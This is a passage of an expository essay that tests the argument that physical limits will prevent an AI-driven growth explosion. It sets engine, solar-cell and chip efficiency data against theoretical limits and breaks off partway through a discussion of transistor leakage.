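# Diminishing Returns in Technology and Physical Limits on AI Progress

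## The argument and the terms it needs

Some technologies are close to the physical limits on their performance. Electric motors, for example, already turn most of the electricity they use into motion, so engineers can raise their efficiency by only a few percentage points. By contrast, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years for about half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law, and artificial intelligence (AI) developed using the cheaper computation that resulted. People who forecast AI therefore ask whether chips and the algorithms that run on them will reach a limit as motors did, how far away that limit is, and whether progress might become too expensive to continue long before then.

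In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation of machines building a more capable one. Some forecasters expect such a process to raise economic growth from a few percent a year to rates many times higher.

### Vinding's argument

The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, counted physical limits among his grounds for doubting this. Electric pumps and motors, he noted, run at around 90 percent efficiency, and the best solar panels convert more than 40 percent of the light that reaches them, so no invention can make them a hundred times more efficient. Together with points from his other essays, the argument has this form:

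1. Many key technologies already work so near their maximum efficiency that nobody can improve them much further. Measurements of real machines, set against the physical maximum for each, bear on this premise.
2. Chips are nearing a limit of their own, because engineers cannot go on shrinking transistors. The relevant evidence includes historical records of chip performance, physical theory, engineering models of future chips and test devices that compute in other ways. The brain also matters here, as a working computer of a different make.
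3. Better software will not make up for slower hardware, because growth in software has largely followed growth in hardware. Results on algorithms bear on this.
4. The parts of an economy that have stopped improving hold back the whole. Data on energy supply and chip production bear on this, as do estimates that combine several constraints.
5. Therefore AI is unlikely to set off explosive growth.

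Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* illustrates the bottleneck premise with a thought experiment. If a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress, and further progress would again depend on improving the entire economy.

Motors can support the conclusion in two ways. One is an analogy, in which chips will hit a ceiling because motors did. The other is a bottleneck, because an economy full of clever software still needs motors, pumps and power lines, which can no longer supply the gains they supplied in the twentieth century. Vinding relies mainly on the bottleneck. The analogy needs separate support from physics, since a motor's 90 percent efficiency has no bearing on how many joules a multiplication must use.

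Vinding argues that a growth explosion is not the most likely outcome, but he does not predict that growth will stop. Elsewhere he estimates a less than 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will lead to an economy that doubles in under a year. Thorstad (2024) makes a related argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in a philosophy journal. He argues that people who expect AI to quickly become far more intelligent than humans rely on growth assumptions they have not supported.

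*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, separates two meanings of "explosive" growth: growth that is merely faster than exponential, and growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. The second is hard to achieve because the time it takes better AI to produce still better AI would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Any physical ceiling rules out literal infinity, but a ceiling restricts how far a technology can go and not, by itself, how quickly. Whether it also rules out a long burst of very fast growth therefore depends on how far away it is.

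### Physical limits, design limits and diminishing returns

A *physical limit* follows from the laws of nature and holds for every possible design. For example, no motor can deliver more energy than it draws, and no signal can travel faster than light. A *design limit* holds for only one way of building a thing. Propellers lose efficiency steeply as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, which limited the speed of propeller aircraft but not of jets. *Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of effort or resource yields less improvement than the last, whether or not there is a limit to the total improvement.

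Diminishing returns and physical limits can occur separately. The electric telegraph raised the speed of long-distance messages from that of a horse to a large fraction of the speed of light in a single step, so it came close to the physical limit with hardly any diminishing returns beforehand. Returns can also shrink for as long as anyone measures them without any sign of a limit.

For chips, the design limit and the physical limit are far apart. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve by a factor of about 100 within the current paradigm, which is a design limit. It estimates a factor of about a million in total if chips approached the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit, and possibly more if computers avoided erasing information. The second figure is 10,000 times the first, so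 the claim that chips are near their limit may be roughly right for today's designs but badly wrong if it refers to what physics allows. Vinding's premise about chips concerns a design limit. He grants that some other kind of hardware may replace silicon, but considers it quite unclear whether this will happen.

Estimates of physical limits may also change as our understanding of physics does. Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, accepts this but argues that some fundamental limit would remain even after large revisions. He writes that under present physics and at present growth rates, humanity could exhaust the possible gains in computing power within perhaps 250 years. A limit that far off would have little effect on the next two decades.

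### Two curves that start out alike

An imaginary AI system gets 40 percent of its test questions wrong, and engineers keep multiplying the computation behind it by ten. On the first curve below, every tenfold increase removes a fifth of the remaining errors, without limit. This is a power law, in which the error in percent is 40 × x^(−0.097), where x is the computation relative to the start. On the second curve, the error follows 5 + 35 × x^(−0.116) and falls towards a floor of 5 percent, which puts a ceiling on performance of 95 percent correct.

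| Input, relative to the start | Error on the power law | Error on the curve with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 2.7% | 6.4% |

The curves differ by at most a quarter of a percentage point over the first thousandfold increase. A test with 1,000 questions has a sampling error of more than one point, so nobody could tell from such a test which curve the system was on.

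The two curves diverge later. On the power law, every halving of the error takes about 1,300 times as much computation. On the curve with a floor, halving the error from 40 to 20 percent takes about 1,500 times as much, halving it again to 10 percent takes a further factor of about 13,000, and no amount of computation brings it down to 5 percent. Returns diminish on both curves. Even on the power law, the first tenfold increase in computation removes eight percentage points of error and the twelfth removes 0.7, so whoever pays for the computation may well give up long before the floor on the other curve would matter.

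Discussions of AI often confuse two senses of "diminishing returns". Larger AI systems have always had diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, but the essayist Gwern points out in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that people who announce them mean results worse than the known power laws predict.

Forecasts over time run into the same difficulty. Forecasters often fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point where growth starts to slow, and levels off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain what goes wrong with the help of a general growth equation:

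y′ = k · H(y) · y

Here y is the level reached so far, y′ its rate of change and k the early growth rate. H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling L. Early data are collected while H is still close to 1, so they carry plenty of information about k and very little about L. In one constructed family of curves, with H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), damping does not begin until y reaches half the ceiling. Curves from this family with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide until the lowest of them is halfway up, so even unlimited noise-free measurements below that point could not distinguish them.

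Fits to real, noisy data also err in a consistent direction. They tend to place the inflection point close to the forecast date and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the data series. One of the most useful kinds is an independently known ceiling, which physics may be able to provide for chips.

A dispute over AI progress has followed this pattern. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a software task would take a human if the system can complete it half the time. METR reported that time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading systems, the last of them released in November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already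 passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve fitted the points much more closely than METR's exponential did, but they caution that the two fits optimised different things and are not directly comparable. They also concede that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

METR went on adding systems until May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the longer record and did not challenge its exponential growth, which is hard to reconcile with a turning point in mid-2025. They did find a problem with the scale. Across METR's 228 tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and then climbs steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold gains in task time, so whether a record shows diminishing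 returns can depend on the unit of measurement.

### The units

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. Orders of magnitude add when the factors they represent are multiplied, so they are convenient for comparing very different amounts of remaining room for improvement. A motor at 90 percent efficiency can improve by a factor of 1.11 at most, or about 0.05 orders of magnitude.

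A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Researchers measure the size of an AI training run in total FLOP. Energy efficiency is the number of *FLOP per joule*. A one-watt device uses one joule each second, so a chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP per second achieves 10^12 FLOP per joule. Adding a second identical chip doubles the speed but doesn't change the efficiency.

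Comparisons of FLOP per joule mean little without the *numerical precision*, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while eight bits can represent only 256. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and move less data to and from memory, so each operation uses less energy. If a manufacturer quotes a new chip at 4 bits and the old one at 16, part of the apparent gain comes from the change of format. The saving is real if the AI system works just as well with less precise numbers, but engineers can halve the number of bits only a few times, because four halvings reduce 16 bits to one.

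Algorithms also improve, reaching the same performance with fewer operations. *Effective compute* combines both kinds of progress by multiplying the physical computation by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If a laboratory uses ten times as many FLOP as before, and its new algorithm needs a third as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

### Where AI could meet a ceiling

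Effective compute can be written as a product of three quantities:

effective compute = FLOP per joule × joules used × algorithmic gain

Each may reach its own limit. Chips may stop yielding more operations per joule. The supply of energy and hardware may stop growing, but until it does, total computation can increase without better chips, as long as factories make more of them and power stations can power them. Algorithms may reach a point where no method can achieve the same performance with less computation. Forethought uses nearly the same division, which it calls chip technology, chip production and software, and notes that the three move at very different speeds: training a new leading AI system takes about three months, bringing new chip technology through the factories takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

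Because the formula multiplies three factors, the total can keep rising when one of them stalls. Vinding's conclusion therefore needs more than a stall in chip efficiency. The other two factors must also stall, or depend on chips so closely that they slow down too. Vinding claims such dependence when he remarks that software growth has followed hardware growth. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives this claim some support. Some algorithmic innovations help only at large scale, so software may be unable to advance quickly unless training runs grow too. In that case the multiplication in the formula is only approximate, because the size of the algorithmic gain depends on how much computation a laboratory has. Epoch AI considers this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and sees plausible ways for automated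 researchers to get around the obstacle.

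## Measured efficiency of other technologies

Vinding's figures for motors and pumps come from *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a post by the physicist Tom Murphy on his blog Do the Math. Murphy wanted to know how long an economy could keep growing after its energy supply stopped growing. Higher efficiency would sustain growth for a while, so he estimated how much each of the main uses of energy could still improve. He wrote that electric motors, pumps, battery charging, hydroelectric power and electricity transmission run at "near perfect efficiency (often around 90%)".

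Other devices in his survey had more room. Heat engines, which turn heat into motion, accounted for about two-thirds of American energy use and wasted most of it. Power stations ran at 30 to 40 percent efficiency and car engines at 15 to 25 percent. Physics caps the efficiency of any heat engine at

(T_hot − T_cold) / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. An engine working between 1,500 K and room temperature, about 300 K, therefore cannot exceed 80 percent, and Murphy doubted that engineers could double the efficiency of existing engines. He put refrigerators, heat pumps and LED lamps within a factor of about three of their limits. Society as a whole might double its energy efficiency, he concluded, though he allowed that others might prefer a factor of three or four. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, a comment in the journal Nature Physics,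 took a similar view: most applications have much less than a factor of ten left.

Murphy mentioned computers only in passing, as a field where new devices do the same job with far less energy. The sentence Vinding quoted describes the most efficient group in a mixed list of machines that convert or move energy.

### Examples from the other end

A commenter on Vinding's essay accused him of cherry-picking and offered counterexamples, drawing on a book that Anders Sandberg was writing about ultimate limits. A typical field turns about 0.1 percent of the sunlight it receives into food, and feeding the crop to animals reduces that by another factor of ten. Crushing rock, a large use of energy in mining, is about 1 percent efficient. Heat pumps, which warm a house by moving heat in from outdoors, deliver about four times as much energy in heat as they use in electricity, while the physical limit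 is about 30 times when it is 10 °C colder outside than inside.

That ratio of heat delivered to electricity used is the coefficient of performance, and its upper bound is T_hot / (T_hot − T_cold). For a room at 293 K (20 °C) and outdoor air at 283 K, the bound is 293/10, or about 29, so the reader's figure is correct. But the bound depends heavily on the outdoor temperature. If the outdoor air is 30 °C colder than the room, the bound falls to 293/30, or just under 10, and a heat pump with a coefficient of 4 is within a factor of 2.5 of it. Murphy's "factor of two or three" and the reader's factor of seven can therefore both be right about the same machine at different outdoor temperatures. A fair comparison needs the machine's measured performance at the temperatures used for the bound, which neither of them gave.

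About half the energy in sunlight arrives at wavelengths that plants cannot use for photosynthesis, and a wheat plant uses part of the energy it captures to grow roots and straw. No field of wheat could therefore turn all of the missing 99.9 percent into food, although another way of making food might use the energy that wheat cannot.

Vinding replied that he had offered Murphy's list as examples of key technologies close to their limits, not as a representative sample of all technologies. He added long-distance communication as another example. His reply narrows the premise to the claim that some important technologies are near their limits. This is plainly true, but it leaves open whether any particular technology, such as a computer chip, is one of them.

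The devices on Murphy's list (motors, pumps, hydroelectric turbines and power lines) all take in electricity or mechanical motion and put out one or the other. Thermodynamics does not require these devices to lose energy. Their losses come from friction, turbulence and electrical resistance, which engineers have spent more than a century reducing. Heaters, lamps, crops and engines that burn fuel have larger losses for other reasons. Whether "many technologies" are near their limits therefore depends on how many of each kind are in the sample.

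### Two surveys of energy devices

One way to avoid selective examples is to include every major device and weight each by the energy that passes through it. Cullen and Allwood (2010) did this for the whole world in *Theoretical efficiency limits for energy conversion devices*. They found that only 11 percent of the energy people extract ends up in useful form, so perfect devices could cut energy demand by almost 90 percent.

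Cullen (2009), in *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, the doctoral thesis behind that result, sets out the method. He traced the world's energy supply in 2005, about 475 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), through refineries and power stations to 14 kinds of final device. For each step he estimated an *exergy* efficiency. Exergy is the amount of mechanical work that a quantity of energy could do at best. Electricity can become work almost completely, but warm water can yield very little, so a joule of warm water counts for much less than a joule of electricity. In symbols:

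exergy efficiency = energy efficiency × quality factor

Gas burners deliver 64 percent of their fuel's energy as heat, but that heat has a quality factor of only 21 percent, so their exergy efficiency is 13 percent. Cullen multiplied the efficiencies of each step from fuel to device. For electric motors, he used 93 percent for preparing the fuel, 32 percent for generating and distributing the electricity, and 56 percent for the motor, which gives 17 percent overall.

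Cullen's 56 percent is lower than Murphy's 90 because Murphy counted the motion of the motor's shaft as useful output, while Cullen counted the moving water or air delivered by the pump or compressor that the motor drives. Those machines can waste much of the output of a nearly perfect motor. Cullen's averages are rough because nobody had measured the world's stock of devices directly. He started from published estimates for 1990 and scaled them up to 2005 with data on each sector's energy use.

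Engineers do not expect to build perfect devices. Cullen judged that power stations that burn fuel are unlikely to get much beyond 65 percent efficiency, because burning destroys part of the fuel's exergy before any turbine can use it. In *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*, Paoli and Cullen (2019) therefore asked how efficient each kind of device could become, given unavoidable losses. They ignored cost and present manufacturing methods, but required that a better device deliver no less power for its size or weight.

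They estimated these limits for gas turbines, boilers and coolers by building physical models and setting each design parameter, such as the temperature at a turbine's inlet, to the highest value that experts considered reachable. For piston engines, motors and lamps, they listed the sources of energy loss and estimated how much engineers could reduce each one. Using amorphous metals could cut energy losses in the iron cores of industrial motors by 60 to 75 percent, for instance, while losses in the stationary copper windings could fall by only 15 to 25 percent. To account for uncertainty, they drew 5,000 random samples from the plausible range of each quantity.

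They then applied the results to the United Kingdom's energy use in 2013. Devices there turned about 69 percent of the energy delivered to them into useful form. At the technical limit they would reach 88 percent, and the country would need 25 percent less energy, with most of the saving in transport. Replacing every device with the best model already on sale would save about 16 percent, well over half of the saving possible at the technical limit.

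Technical limits rest on engineering judgement, and some appear inconsistent with measured efficiencies. For motors in shops and offices, Paoli and Cullen list a best available efficiency of 96.5 percent but a technical limit of about 95 percent. No motor can exceed its own limit, so the two figures probably describe motors of different sizes.

### Why the choice of limit matters

Efficiency could improve by a factor of nine according to the first survey and about 1.3 according to the second. The estimates differ partly because Paoli and Cullen left out power stations and refineries, but more because the two pairs of researchers compared the devices with different standards.

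A household gas boiler's energy efficiency is much higher than its exergy efficiency. The best boilers transfer about 93 percent of the energy in their gas to the water, and Paoli and Cullen put the limit for gas boilers at about 101 percent. (The figure can exceed 100 because the usual measure of a fuel's energy omits the heat in its exhaust steam, some of which a good boiler recovers.) By this measure, gas boilers have little room left to improve. Their exergy efficiency, however, is only around 15 percent, because they use a flame at well over 1,000 °C just to warm water.

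The boiler is close to a design limit, but heating a house is a long way from its physical limit, so the room for improvement is in replacing the boiler. A power station with an efficiency of 60 percent, close to the best that Cullen reported, could burn the same gas to generate electricity for a heat pump with a coefficient of performance of 3. Each joule of gas would then put 1.8 joules of heat into the house, minus losses in the power lines.

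Replacing a device in this way can save more energy than perfecting it. Eyre, an energy researcher at Oxford, estimated in a thought experiment that switching from sources that produce heat, such as gas and petrol, to sources that produce work, such as wind and solar electricity, could cut final energy demand by up to 40 percent. That is more than the 25 percent that Paoli and Cullen expected from bringing existing kinds of device to their limits, although the two figures rest on different assumptions.

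The measured gain from replacing one technology with another also depends on which steps are counted. In Murphy's example, an electric drive train turns 70 percent of its electricity into motion, 3.5 times the 20 percent efficiency of a petrol engine. If the electricity comes from a fossil-fuel plant that is 40 percent efficient, through power lines that are 90 percent efficient, the overall efficiency from fuel to motion is only 25 percent.

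### How solar cells passed a limit

Solar cells are the clearest recent case of engineers getting past a design limit. An ordinary cell has one junction, made from one semiconductor. Each semiconductor has a *band gap*, the least energy a particle of light must carry to release an electron. Particles with less energy pass through unused, while each particle with more releases one electron and its surplus energy turns to heat. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts, so a particle of blue light carrying 2.8 electronvolts loses at least 1.7 electronvolts. A material with a wider gap wastes less of the energy in blue light but absorbs less of the red light. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest efficiency this trade-off allows. The modern value of the Shockley–Queisser limit is 33.7 percent for a single junction in ordinary sunlight.

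Single-junction silicon cells have come close to their efficiency ceiling. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026) gives the Chinese manufacturer LONGi's latest record for such a cell as 28.13 percent, up from 28.04 percent. One would expect gains this small near a ceiling.

A tandem cell avoids the compromise by using two junctions. The top layer, made of a perovskite (one of a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as thin films), has a wide band gap and absorbs blue and green light. The silicon underneath absorbs the red and infrared light that passes through. LONGi's tandem cells reached 33.9 percent in November 2023, just above the single-junction limit, and 34.6 percent in June 2024, according to pv Europe's *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells* (2026). In July 2026, the company presented a cell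 certified at 35.5 percent. Tandem cells also have a limit, of up to 43 percent according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026).

The Shockley–Queisser limit applies to cells with one junction. LONGi's cell has two, so it did not break the limit. The physical limit for solar power of any design follows from the formula for heat engines. The sun's surface is at about 5,800 K, so a device at 300 K could convert at most (5,800 − 300)/5,800, or about 95 percent, of the energy it receives. A fuller treatment of sunlight lowers that figure slightly. Vinding's figure of more than 40 percent for the best panels also depends on stacked junctions, usually under sunlight concentrated by lenses or mirrors.

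Moving from single-junction to tandem solar cells brings a modest gain in efficiency. The theoretical limit rises from 33.7 to 43 percent, a factor of 1.28, and LONGi's tandem record is 1.26 times its single-junction record. Efficiency also falls as devices get larger. PV Tech reports 34.3 percent for a tandem cell of 261 square centimetres and 31.4 percent for the better of two complete modules.

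A third junction raises the efficiency limit again, but current triple-junction cells are less efficient than tandems. EPFL's *Record efficiency for perovskite-silicon triple-junction solar cells* describes a cell with two perovskite layers on silicon that reached 30.02 percent, built by researchers at the Swiss institutes EPFL and CSEM. Their first attempt, in 2018, reached 13 percent. In a press release quoted in Optics & Photonics News' *Record-Breaking Triple-Junction Solar Cells*, Christophe Ballif, one of the researchers, put the potential at "well above 40%". A new design may therefore be less efficient for years than the one it could eventually replace.

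Researchers still often set new records for solar cell efficiency. Martin Green's group at the University of New South Wales has published tables of the best solar cells for 33 years, and pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports 21 new results in the latest edition.

### Distances from the limit

The table below divides each limit by the measured performance, which gives the largest improvement still possible under that limit.

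| Technology | Measured value | Limit | Kind of limit | Factor left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial electric motor | 96.8% | 97.8–98.2% | Design | 1.01 | Paoli and Cullen |
| Ship's diesel engine | 55% | 60–66% | Design | 1.1–1.2 | Paoli and Cullen |
| Air conditioner (cooling per unit of electricity) | 8.5 | 9–11 | Design | 1.1–1.3 | Paoli and Cullen |
| Battery charging | 85% | 100% | Physical | 1.2 | Do the Math |
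| Silicon solar cell, one junction | 28.13% | 33.7% | Design | 1.2 | PV Tech; pv Europe |
| Silicon–perovskite tandem cell | 35.5% | 43% | Design | 1.2 | pv Europe |
| Industrial gas turbine | 43% | 59–62% | Design | 1.4 | Paoli and Cullen |
| The same tandem cell, against any solar design | 35.5% | 95% | Physical | 2.7 | Formula for heat engines |
| LED lamp (lumens per watt) | 107 | 284–350 | Design | 2.7–3.3 | Paoli and Cullen |
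| Heat pump (heat per unit of electricity) | 3 | 10 | Physical | 3.3 | Cullen |

The solar figures are records from 2026. The other figures are about seven to seventeen years old. The heat pump is a typical model, while most of the rest are the best on the market. LED lamps have improved since the 2015 benchmark in the table, so their factor is now smaller than the table shows.

Even the limit for lamps depends on the choice of spectrum. Murphy took ideal white light to have the spectrum of daylight with the invisible parts removed, and found a maximum of 251 lumens per watt. Paoli and Cullen allowed a spectrum better matched to the human eye, which raises the maximum before losses to between 348 and 414 lumens per watt. Someone can therefore make lamps look closer to their limit or further from it by choosing which spectrum to use.

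Every technology in the table has room to improve by less than a factor of four. A home heat pump on a mild day has room for a factor of seven, and rock crushing and crops would have room for much more if 100 percent were the right bound for them. The premise that many energy technologies have little room left holds for the machines that carry most of the world's energy, as long as "little room" means a factor of a few and people keep using the same kinds of machine.

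### What carries over to chips

Most of these efficiencies are ratios of one amount of energy to another, so measuring one also shows how far it is from 100 percent. FLOP per joule has no maximum built into the unit, so a chip's FLOP per joule doesn't show how close the chip is to its limit.

Cullen ran into the same difficulty outside computing. He distinguished between devices that convert energy and *passive systems*, such as houses and car bodies, which use the converted energy to provide a service. He could not calculate a theoretical limit for passive systems, because a perfectly insulated house would need no heating, and moving a passenger between two places at the same height needs no energy in principle if the trip can take unlimited time. He therefore used practical limits, based on assumptions about how thick walls could be and how light cars could become, and estimated that better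 passive systems could save 73 percent of the energy they use. Arithmetic is also a service in this sense, so a bound on FLOP per joule has to come from an analysis of what an operation requires, including how fast it must finish.

Cullen gave computers, televisions and portable devices an exergy efficiency of 6 percent. But he counted useful energy as heat, motion, light, sound and cooling, so the figure doesn't measure how much calculation is possible per joule.

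The sensitivity of the human eye sets a maximum for lumens per watt, even though the unit looks as open-ended as FLOP per joule. Murphy points out that LEDs are ten times as efficient as old incandescent bulbs and only about a factor of three from the limit. He warns that the steady improvement in lamps since the candle can give the false impression that it will always continue. Neither the large past gains in chips nor the 90 percent efficiency of motors shows how much chips can still improve. Each technology has to be measured against its own limit. Forethought estimates that chips are a factor of about a million from theirs, and if that is even roughly right, they have far more room to improve than anything in the table.

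Lists of efficient machines also have a selection bias that more examples would not remove. Judging whether a technology is near its maximum requires knowing that maximum, which is mostly possible for technologies whose performance is a ratio of energies. Computing, medicine and materials rarely appear on such lists, regardless of how close they are to a limit, because nobody can express their performance as a percentage of a maximum.

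These measurements matter more for Vinding's bottleneck argument, which requires only that the physical economy has little efficiency left to gain. In Murphy's example of a bottleneck, furnaces and water heaters use 10 percent of a country's energy, so making them ten times as efficient saves only 9 percent of the total. Similarly, a huge improvement in chips would do little directly to reduce the energy that trucks and steelworks use.

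Output can still grow when efficiency reaches its limit, because factories can build more motors and build them more cheaply. The price of solar panels has fallen by a far greater factor than their efficiency has risen, and the lower price explains most of their adoption.

Faster growth would reach these limits sooner. Murphy estimated that overall energy efficiency improves by about 1 percent a year, which doubles it in 70 years. The efficiency of the world's conversion devices could double about three times before reaching Cullen and Allwood's theoretical limit, and Cullen's practical limits for passive systems allow nearly two more doublings. At the present pace, those five doublings would take about 350 years. If AI caused the kind of growth that Vinding doubts, and efficiency doubled every year, they would take five years. The physical economy could then grow only by using more energy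 or by shifting towards activities that need very little of it.

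## What past records show about slowdowns and limits

Forecasters often assume that a technology's performance follows an S-curve and slows down only as it nears a limit. If they were right, a slowdown would mean that the limit was close. Researchers have tested this assumption on historical records. Computing also has enough old forecasts of limits to check how they turned out.

### Steps instead of S-curves

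Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using records of 14 technologies in four markets. Performance tended to stay flat for years, jump, and then stay flat again, rather than follow a single S-curve.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended the data to 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, set aside the most recent five years, and tested how well various models predicted performance in those years. Some models assumed steady exponential growth and others an S-curve. Their own model, Step and Wait, estimates the size of a technology's next jump in performance and the wait before it, using the histories of that technology and the others.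 It predicted better than the traditional models. No single exponential rate held across markets, or even for every technology within one market.

A flat stretch in a technology's performance is weak evidence of a limit, since flat stretches are common and often end in a jump. Improvement can also slow for commercial reasons. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on resolution until LCD screens offered compactness. Sood and colleagues argue that such a change in what buyers want slows progress on the older measure. In *Demystifying Disruption*, a study of 36 technologies in seven markets, rival technologies overtook each other more than once, and many coexisted without one displacing the other.

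Sood and colleagues compared each technology's performance with its performance in its first year, not with a physical maximum. Their data therefore cannot show how close a typical technology is to its limit when its progress slows.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well several formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to each past year and compared the forecasts with later costs. The most accurate formula was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A formula in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year was almost as accurate, because production usually grew exponentially.

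The two formulas give different predictions when production stops growing. After its first year, a factory with constant output takes one more year to double its cumulative production, then two years to double it again, then four, then eight. Under Wright's law, its costs would fall more and more slowly even though it had not reached any limit.

### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep an exponential going. They wrote growth as a product:

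growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" used the Moore's law growth rate of 35 percent a year. It estimated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wage of skilled workers. By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or about 6.8 percent a year. The paper also found declines in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

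A steady exponential can therefore hide diminishing returns, as long as someone keeps paying for more researchers. Suppose the number of chip researchers stopped growing, but each doubling of transistor density still made the next one harder at the historical rate. The doubling time would lengthen from two years to four after about 15 years. After 20 years, density would have risen about 80-fold and would still be rising, compared with a rise of about 1,000-fold on the old trend.

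The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about Vinding's conclusion. In the chip data, each 1 percent of growth in research effort supported about 5 percent of growth in density. If AI systems could do the research, effort might grow far faster than it ever has, and falling productivity would not prevent a period of rapid progress. But chip research also needs experiments in factories, which more AI systems would not speed up.

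The 18-fold fall depends on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously. Percentages are the natural measure for questions about economic growth, but someone who values each extra transistor equally would reach the opposite conclusion.

In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) dispute the wider interpretation that ideas are getting harder to find. They matched American companies to their patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, while the link between patents and company growth had stayed fairly stable. The decline was in growth unrelated to patents. However, patents are a rough measure of ideas, and the result does not affect Bloom and colleagues' chip figures,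 which are based on transistor counts.

### The computing record

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, sold in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or about one every two years, so by this count Moore's law has held.

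Moore's original observation was also about cost, because he counted the components on the chips with the lowest cost per component. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a magazine article from 2023, cites industry estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since. It also reports that clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, have been flat since 2004.

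Clock speeds stalled when a second trend, Dennard scaling, ended. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 why smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, turns a current on or off. Each time it switches, it uses energy proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge needed per volt.

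If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4, twice as many fit in the same area. If they also lower the voltage by a factor of 1.4, each transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast, and the energy per switch falls by a factor of 2.8. The chip then makes 2.8 times as many switches per second but uses the same power as before. Each generation of chips was therefore faster without producing more heat.

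The supply voltage could not keep falling, because transistors leak a little current even when they are off. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, a transistor needs a lower threshold, the voltage at which it switches on, and a lower threshold makes it leak more. Kim, Austin and colleagues (2003), in *Leakage Current*, wrote that raising the threshold by 100 millivolts cuts this leakage by a factor of about ten but makes switching about 15 percent slower. The computer engineer Michael Frank (2004), in the lecture slides *Reversible Computing*, noted that at room temperature, leakage in any material can fall by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts added to the threshold.

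From the mid-2000s, engineers lowered the voltage much more slowly. If the voltage does not fall at all, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2.8. With one shrink every two years, energy efficiency would then double every four years, compared with every 1.3 years under full Dennard scaling.

Measured gains in energy efficiency have slowed too, though by less than that. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that FLOP per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law, and has doubled every 2.7 years since. (CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all present chips.) Over a decade, the earlier rate gives a 100-fold gain and the later rate a 13-fold gain. The paper cites the same 2.7-year doubling time for graphics processors, the type of chip that runs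 most AI, over the 15 years to 2023. That figure is for 32-bit numbers only, so it leaves out any gain from switching to shorter ones.

### The leakage that did not take over

In the early 2000s many engineers expected leakage to become the main use of power in chips. A chip's total power is

P = A × C × V² × f + V × I

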